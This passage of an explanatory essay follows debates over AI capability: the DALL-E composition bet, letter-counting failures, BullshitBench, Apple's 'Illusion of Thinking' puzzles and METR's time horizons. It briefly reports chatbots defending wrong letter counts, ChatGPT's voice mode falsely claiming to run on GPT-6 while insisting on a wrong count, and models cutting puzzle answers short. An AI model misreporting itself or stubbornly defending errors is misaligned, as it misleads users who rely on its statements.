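Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a 2023 podcast interview with Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*, he described some of his core beliefs as collapsing and feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. Asked how soon, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought 20 and part had no idea. He still noticed failures, such as a recent ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. But he added that such nonsense was "being reduced over time". He was now comparing how often absurd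 answers occurred at different dates, whereas in 2022 he had used them to judge what kind of thing GPT-3 was.

Hofstadter was still criticizing GPT-4's writing in July 2023, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quoted his warning against treating such systems as reliable authorities. Two years later, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he said that an explosion of machine intelligence was "very possible" and that he was very frightened, but he gave no date. His alarm is one eminent person's opinion, and it is no better evidence about the future than his earlier doubts were.

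### The bet about a raven with a key

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, made pictures from written descriptions. It was good at including the objects a user asked for but bad at matching each object with its description. A user who asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube might get the blue one on top, or two cubes of mixed colors. Researchers call this a failure to bind attributes to objects.

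The likely cause, as OpenAI's own researchers suggested, was how DALL-E 2 represented a description. It relied on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP condenses a whole caption into a single list of numbers, and DALL-E 2 drew its picture largely from such a list. During training, CLIP had to pick out the right caption for a photograph from thousands of others, which mostly required registering what was in the photograph. Hardly any of the wrong captions were the right one with two colors swapped, so the training did little to make CLIP record which color went with which cube.

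Alexander ran into the problem when he tried to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that these mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence. In June 2022 they agreed to a bet that would run for three years and use five prompts:

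- a stained glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Each scene contains a detail that could easily end up in the wrong place. In most pictures of a man, a cat and a top hat, for example, the man wears the hat. A generator would get ten tries at each of the five prompts, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

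In September 2022, Scott Alexander announced that he had already won the bet, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Vitor and other readers objected, and Alexander withdrew the claim. About two years later, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that a newer Google model got four of the five prompts right, failing only the stained glass raven, though the post's writer was the only judge. Alexander declared victory again in the summer of 2025, using pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and this time the result stood.

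The bet's terms were easier to meet than they look. A generator that got each scene right only one time in five would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. The bet therefore settled whether a generator could produce such pictures, but not how reliably. It was also a single bet on five prompts, which is far less evidence than a forecasting tournament would provide.

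Alexander was right about the outcome but may have been wrong about the reason. He predicted that a successor to DALL-E 2 would be much bigger but "otherwise basically no different". But GPT-4o generated images with the same model that handled language, whereas DALL-E 2 generated them from a CLIP embedding, so GPT-4o's success doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

Many members of the public made the same argument about malformed hands. In 2022 and early 2023, image generators often drew people with six or seven fingers, and many people learned to spot AI pictures by counting them. Hands are small in most photographs, their fingers overlap in many different ways, and captions almost never mention how many fingers are visible. Newer generators soon drew ordinary hands much better, so counting fingers became an unreliable test.

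### Marcus's argument that the weakness remains

Marcus had anticipated this kind of progress. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. In deep learning, the method behind all these models, large neural networks learn from examples. He argued that it works well when rough results are good enough, but can't be trusted when mistakes are serious and situations are unusual. Bigger models had kept getting better at predicting text, but he thought this was different from understanding it and wasn't guaranteed to continue. He wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

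The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that the world contains an unlimited number of unusual situations, and training data cover rare situations thinly compared with common ones. When developers fix a famous error, they cover one more situation, but the weakness that produced the error remains and will show up in the next unusual case. On this view, such fixes are expected and are not evidence against the diagnosis of an underlying weakness.

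*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander's follow-up, quotes Marcus as conceding that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Marcus denied that the underlying problem had gone away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he also complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him, and said he had never claimed that GPT's failures proved statistical AI to be a dead end.

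Alexander and Marcus agreed about much of the pattern. Alexander described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails, a bigger model passes it, and the critics find a slightly less trivial one. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, admitted to having "a shtick". Alexander took the cycle as a reason to expect the next failure to disappear too, while Marcus took it as a sign that nobody had dealt with the cause. Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled that Marcus, Davis, Hofstadter and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

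Anyone who expected later models to keep failing on the published prompts was wrong, usually within three years. People did keep finding new absurd failures, such as the question about walking to a car wash, but predicting this revealed little because such failures turn up at any pace of progress. Marcus's diagnosis can be tested only as a claim about how often models fail. If the weakness remains, they should fail new examples of the same kind about as often as before.

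### Famous prompts and fresh ones

The old prompts can't measure that rate, because later models may have been trained on them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* gave the answer to its puzzle about the table, which is to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A model trained on the article could repeat this answer without being any better at reasoning about physical objects.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was also correcting published errors by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reported that GPT-3 had once given a different wild explanation each time it was asked about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. It now gave the same sensible sentence every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The repetition looks suspicious, but Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 model had become less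 variable in general. When they and Alexander separately tried a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean clothing for court was a bathing suit, the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical.

Fresh variants help separate these explanations. A tester keeps the structure of a prompt and changes its surface, for example by replacing the table and doorway with a sofa and an elevator. If a model passes the famous version 95% of the time and equally hard new versions 60% of the time (illustrative figures), much of its success on the famous version comes from familiarity. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. But testers can choose variants to suit a conclusion. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) published new prompts that GPT-3 mostly failed and described them as "somewhat cherry-picked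 for failure".

For images, there is little evidence from fresh prompts. In 2025, one reader of Alexander's blog gave ChatGPT's free image generator altered versions of scenes that Marcus had used in 2022. It correctly stacked a purple sphere on a red block on a blue one, and put a horse on a cowboy's back. But it made many errors when asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Most people write with their right hand, and watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten. By then the generator could give a block the right color, but it could still produce a very common image instead of following the instructions.

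BullshitBench, a set of 100 new questions by Peter Gostev, tests whether models reject questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, a company that compares AI models, published results in 2026. Three language models judged whether each answer clearly rejected the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 12% of the time and its later GPT-5.4 did so 48% of the time. Scores for Google's models rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, which is a flaw, although the other two judges came from Anthropic's competitors.

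OpenAI's and Google's scores tripled or quadrupled, so Arena's remark that the companies "have not improved much" is odd. The failure rate fell on questions that were new to every model, so the weakness could be reduced. But GPT-5.4 still failed to clearly reject about half of the questions, four years after Hofstadter's article and long after chatbots could answer his examples. People who took those correct answers to mean that models now recognized nonsense were badly mistaken.

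The results also suggest that size alone doesn't solve such problems. Larger models did better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that scale alone doesn't produce the skill. The 91% score also counts against Marcus's position, because it came from a language model built on deep learning.

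Extra reasoning did not reliably help either, and its effect could differ even between closely related kinds of error. For several families of models, letting the model write out intermediate steps before answering made it worse at rejecting nonsense. Arena suggests that training models to reason this way teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive. But *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found the opposite with questions that assume a false claim. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B was right about 41.0% of the false claims without reasoning and 60.7% with a medium amount, but its accuracy on partly true claims fell from 25.7% to 7.9%.

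Arena has put all its questions online, so future models may train on them. Measuring the same weakness again will require new ones.

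## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Extra reasoning largely fixed the most famous failure of 2024. That summer, people noticed that leading chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which has three. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both answered two, according to TechCrunch's *Why AI can’t spell ‘strawberry’* (2024). Some chatbots also defended the mistake. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) quotes one as replying that the r in "straw" "doesn't change the overall count".

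### From letters to tokens

A language model usually receives text as tokens rather than separate letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The cuts also depend on capitals, spaces and punctuation. The paper lists 16 versions of the word that use 22 different tokens between them. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, the word with a space in front is a single token, number 101830.

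Tokens shorten the text a model has to process, which saves a lot of computation. But the number 101830 doesn't indicate that the word has ten letters or that three of them are r's. The model has to recall the spelling from its training, much like a person who hears the word spoken, and then pick out the r's and count them. Chatbots in 2024 often answered such a short question immediately, so they had to do all of this in the computation that produced a single token, the number in the answer.

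This explains why mistakes were likely, but not why the wrong answer was so often two. Models could also miscount after recalling the spelling correctly. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes one that wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two r's.

### Tests of the tokenization explanation

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested tokenization against other explanations. They asked nine models how often a given letter appeared in each of 500 random English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight smaller open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

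The letter being counted appeared at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer must have been "one" for more than three-quarters of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models and come close to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score also depended on the wording of the question, rising to 93.4% when Xu and Ma asked how often the letter "shows up" in the word.

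To test the tokenization explanation, the researchers put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and also forced the tokenizer to supply the word one letter at a time. Neither change reliably helped. They also tested whether models lacked practice with separate letters, by asking them to judge the sentiment of film reviews spelled out letter by letter. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text. A third theory was that models struggle with words that have many different letters, but accuracy didn't fall as the number of different letters rose. It did fall once words reached about ten letters in length. Having the model reason before it answered helped most consistently, and brought GPT-4o close to 100% accuracy.

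Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, reached a different conclusion by training small models from scratch. They invented vocabularies of random multi-letter tokens and 19 tasks, 12 of them involving letters, such as removing every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None of the tasks involved counting. The models failed the letter tasks almost completely for a long time, then improved abruptly.

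With a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, a model with 150 million parameters reached this point after 81,000 training steps and one with 45 million after 180,000. One with 10 million didn't reach it in 750,000 steps. Cosma and colleagues attribute the delay to how rarely people write about which letters a word contains, which means a model must piece together each token's spelling from scattered hints. The skill appears once the model has linked enough tokens to their letters. Their theory predicts that the training needed grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should require about 1.41 times as much training. The two larger models needed 1.36 and 1.44 times as much.

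Cosma and colleagues call tokenization a fundamental limitation, while Xu and Ma say they have refuted it as the cause. But Cosma and colleagues studied how models learn spelling, whereas Xu and Ma altered the input to models that had already learned to work with tokens. If tokenization had left those models poor at handling letters, supplying letters afterwards might not help. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, also object that inserting extra characters makes the input longer and unlike the models' training text. Tokenization could make spelling slow to learn, as Cosma and colleagues found, and a large model could still have learned enough of it by 2024 to succeed when it worked through the question.

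The clearer disagreement is about the remedy. Cosma and colleagues would add a small module that gives the model access to the letters, while Xu and Ma would have the model reason before answering.

Uzan and Pinter found that the effect of how a string is split into tokens depends on the task. They asked seven models about the letters in a large sample of strings taken from real text. The number of tokens in a string had almost no correlation with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). The length of the string (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. But when models had to find the position of a letter, they did worse if it was inside a long token. The weak correlation for counting doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of errors, because the models received every string as tokens and the correlation only compares strings split into more or fewer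 of them.

Rabe and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same data in the same order, but in one of them, the numbers representing each token also encoded its spelling. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. So hiding the spelling causes errors, but a small model with access to it still got most counts wrong, and neither model could spell a word backwards.

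Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that did little better than chance at counting letters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct count from the models' internal activity. The probes often succeeded, but the models' last layers made the correct answer less likely.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, warn that a probe may detect something stored with the word, or a shortcut such as its length, instead of a count the model has worked out. In 16 open models, they found that about 70% of the information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters was already present in its tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with. Asking the models about the letters produced a further signal late in the network,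 and this signal was stronger in larger models. So the models had some knowledge of spelling, but it remains unclear how often they had worked out the right count and failed to give it.

### Spelling the word out

Users soon found a workaround. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking the chatbot to list the letters of "strawberry" in order and then count the r's in its list. GPT-4o answered correctly when prompted this way. Once the model has written the letters separately, each one is its own token in the text the model is working from, so it no longer has to recall the spelling while counting. It can also write down a running total.

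OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did this without being asked. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning it was trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Its code name was "Strawberry", and a Language Log post in August had raised the question of whether the project would add the ability to count. The *Primer* reports that o1-preview answered three after about 22 seconds.

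Counting step by step can be clumsy. In a reasoning trace printed in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model first says "strawberry" has eight letters, then leaves out the final y and counts nine. It then numbers all the letters from S (1) to Y (10), but writes that it may have the wrong word. Writing the letters down gave the model a chance to correct its mistakes, which it wouldn't have had if it had answered immediately.

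Developers can also train a model on letter counting itself, but the skill may not carry over to similar tasks. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

### What commentators concluded, and the following year

TechCrunch presented the miscount as a sign that AI models "don't have brains", and joked that everyone could rejoice because there might still be time before people had to bow down to AI.

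About two weeks later, OpenAI published results for o1 on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In programming, a system built on o1 placed at the 49th percentile of human contestants under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's system for the 2025 contest placed at the 98th percentile.

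Anyone who took the miscount as a sign that language models couldn't reason, or would soon stop improving, was proved wrong within a year. The error came largely from how the models received text, and hard mathematics problems rarely depend on spelling. The miscount did expose one real weakness in reasoning, because chatbots often answered immediately when they needed to work through a question. But this weakness was a reason to expect progress, since people could already see that GPT-4o did much better when told to take its time. Training models to take their time by default helped with both spelling and mathematics.

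Even letter counting had been improving. On CharBench's version of the task, the error rate almost halved, from 20.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10.6% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was still wrong often enough for users to take plenty of screenshots of its mistakes.

### What models still get wrong

Character-level mistakes continued after reasoning models arrived. In January 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* discussed a test in which DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had to write a paragraph where the second letters of the sentences spelled "CODE". It used the first letters instead and described them as the second. Rabe and colleagues found that recent models passed the original "strawberry" question but failed on small variations. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* makes the same point about deliberate misspellings.

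One kind of counting has hardly improved. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked them to count the items without tools such as a calculator or programming language. Each model was nearly always right up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed at 317.

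Tokenization is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the commas keep the items apart. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. A model can number the letters of "strawberry" because it can use the letters and their order to keep its place. In a row of identical items, it can write down "30" but can't easily find the thirtieth item again.

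The median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold across release years, which is a measured trend, unlike a viral screenshot. The limit may also be relevant to more serious work, since among 24 models, those with higher limits tended to have longer METR time horizons, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. This link held after they corrected for having screened 66 benchmarks, but they don't claim that counting is necessary for long tasks. METR's time horizons grew far more than 1.6-fold in those years, so a nearly fixed counting limit evidently didn't stop models from completing longer tasks. A model that can run code can also count the items with one short program.

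Users can't easily tell which of these failures are superficial. To someone who knows nothing about tokens, a wrong letter count looks much like a wrong sum or a wrong dose of medicine, and the chatbot may sound equally sure of all three. In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's went viral. The word has four, and the chatbot had just spelled it out correctly. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the chatbot also claimed to be running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so. The video was therefore not evidence of how well GPT-6 counts letters.

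It did show that the product people were using was unreliable at spelling. Anyone who wanted help with a crossword or a product code had good reason not to trust it, whatever caused the error. The man who made the video asked why the voice mode didn't consult the stronger model when a user repeatedly objected. According to Landymore, the employee called this a "good point".

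## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reported that leading reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. The result became famous, and journalists and AI researchers argued about whether the whole approach behind reasoning models was reaching its limits.

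### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers chose puzzles because exam scores are hard to interpret when a model may have seen the questions in training. The models they tried did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. With a puzzle, a tester can also raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules. There were four:

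- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward
- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too
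- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order

Adding disks, checkers, pairs of people or blocks made each puzzle harder. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that reason before answering with closely related models that don't. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's o3-mini.

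The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

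### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

To move a stack of n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the smaller ones on top of it. The minimum number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, this equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

Each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The last two columns below give the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time. These figures are illustrative and treat mistakes as independent.

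| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that is 99% reliable on every move solves the 5-disk puzzle about 73% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle about 8% of the time. On a chart of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's reliability on each move stays the same.

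### Output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, was the best-known rebuttal. It argued that the experiments had largely measured how much text a model could output. A 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed for the Claude and DeepSeek models, so none of these could have passed with 13 or more disks. Some models also seemed to cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

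This objection explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at 8 disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 4% of the token budget. An early version of the comment put the limit at about 7 disks, which would have explained the collapse. But that figure assumed that models rewrote the entire list at every step of their reasoning, and readers pointed out that they don't. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that most models failed well before they reached the token limit, but still maintained that the models were choosing to stop early.

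In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models usually went wrong long before the end of the list of moves, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10. A tendency to give short answers doesn't explain errors that early.

Two replications support Apple's researchers on this point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and found that they never ran out, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to produce only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, but it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies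 of Gemini working together did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often made legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

### Impossible crossings

Lawsen was most clearly right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included these unsolvable cases and marked every answer as a failure. They later withdrew them, but replied that most models had already begun to fail at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

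Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, and it reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is much easier than it sounds, because two complete pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent. Gemini had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

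Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs, the size at which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. That puzzle is solvable, so the unsolvable cases can't explain the difference. At least part of the weakness was specific to those models, since Gemini was available that summer and didn't have it.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested, did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise rate. The program needs only the three-part rule for moving a stack, applied to smaller and smaller stacks.

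Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, not to obtain solutions. A teacher who asks for an integral to be done by hand already knows the answer, and can't tell whether a student who gets it from software could have worked it out. Shojaee and colleagues added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a good point, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers and a model could reproduce the code from memory. But if a model can do that, it is hard to argue that it failed because it didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

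Apple's own results suggest that models have trouble carrying out the method. When the researchers put the complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This is the paper's best evidence of a real weakness, since many useful jobs consist of following known steps without error. A similar test with Checker Jumping is less convincing because the procedure in that prompt told the model to try each possible move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

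### Small errors that add up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offered an explanation that doesn't involve a collapse of reasoning. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter from many similar ones, and it does this slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up as the task gets longer, and once it passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Losing track of position among similar items would also fit the failures in Dai and Fan's counting test.

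Errors of this kind are not independent, and the simple multiplication behind the table above fitted the data poorly. Raju and Netrapalli derived a formula with two adjustable numbers, r for the noise per token and q for the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If c is the number of moves and r is 0.0001 (an illustrative value), accuracy is almost 100% for 5 disks, 46% for 7, 14% for 8 and 1% for 10. A single smooth curve with a constant noise rate therefore produces a pattern much like the one Apple reported.

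The researchers tested the full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models, two of them made by Google, where Netrapalli works. It fitted many of the results closely, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. So accumulating noise is a good explanation for much of the drop, though probably not all of it. It explains little about the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, where the models went wrong around the fourth move.

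### A study of current models as a forecast

The paper "landed with a splash" in an industry that had staked its hopes for superintelligence on reasoning models, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) said that such models relied on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning capabilities". Edwards (2025) was more cautious in *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, writing that their outputs were "consistent with" pattern matching.

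Two of the headlines that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite went further. Marcus's article in The Guardian was called "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can learn the Tower of Hanoi, but these models were failing to write out 255 moves without any pegs to look at, and Apple gave no human scores for comparison. The Wall Street Journal's headline was a prediction, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". Willison (2025) was less impressed by the study. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a note linking to a defense of it, he thought it resembled a more thorough version of the trick questions already known to defeat language models.

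The collapse could hardly help anyone decide whether progress was fast or had stopped, because it was to be expected either way. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will fall to nearly zero at some number of disks, and a much better model would do the same at a higher number. "The Illusion of Thinking" called the barriers "fundamental", and its main evidence was that every reasoning model struggled more as difficulty rose and then failed completely. This encouraged readers to assume that the limit belongs to the approach and not just to the models of early 2025, which they would have to assume to turn the results into a forecast.

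Counting in disks also makes progress look small. A model that is 99% reliable per move has an even chance of making about 69 moves without a mistake, enough for 6 disks. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of making about 690 moves, enough for 9 disks. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model make ten times as many moves, but the collapse comes only about three disks later.

The paper's one hint about the capability trend was that the reasoning models got further than their non-reasoning counterparts before failing. Reasoning was the newer technique, so if anything, this suggested that models were improving.

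### Later models and a million moves

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Five of the models were newer than those in Apple's study, and the sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in both studies. None could use tools.

Newer models generally reached higher difficulty levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three others collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. In River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, and the rest often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro got furthest in Checker Jumping, yet it was among the models that collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi. No model passed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. The study recorded little more than a pass or a failure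 for each model at each level, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All six models came out in 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Utsho and colleagues interpret the abrupt failures as a sign that models use brittle shortcuts, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow. Their own discussion of the Tower of Hanoi undercuts this interpretation, since they note that if each move is right with probability p, the chance of success is p raised to the number of moves, which falls sharply as disks are added.

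The weakness was real in mid-2025, and it mattered to anyone who wanted a model to carry out hundreds of dependent steps in one answer with nobody checking. It had much less bearing on work that a model could do by writing and running a program. METR's time horizons kept growing over the same months, so the weakness did not stop models from taking on longer jobs.

Engineers could also get around the failure without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning that OpenAI had released before Apple's paper appeared. Each request gave the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for a single move and the resulting position.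 The system repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

where k is the winning margin. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which leaves roughly a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible. The calculation assumes that repeated answers go wrong independently. They mostly did, though one stubborn move took 18 rounds of voting.

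The model had no tools, but ordinary software kept track of the position and counted the votes, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could have solved the puzzle in one long answer. It does bear on why models failed, because in preliminary tests Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as they added disks. Choosing the next move was no harder in a large puzzle than in a small one, as long as the model didn't also have to keep track of every earlier move.

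## METR's time-horizon chart, 2025 to 2026

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do with little or no human help. Since March 2025 it has summarized their progress with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, the critic Nathan Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. People can misread a rising trend line as easily as a screenshot of a funny AI failure, so it matters how METR draws the chart.

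### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take a person from about a second to around 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four file names is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program to convert data from one format to another, given examples of both. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a trading simulation run 30 times as fast as before.

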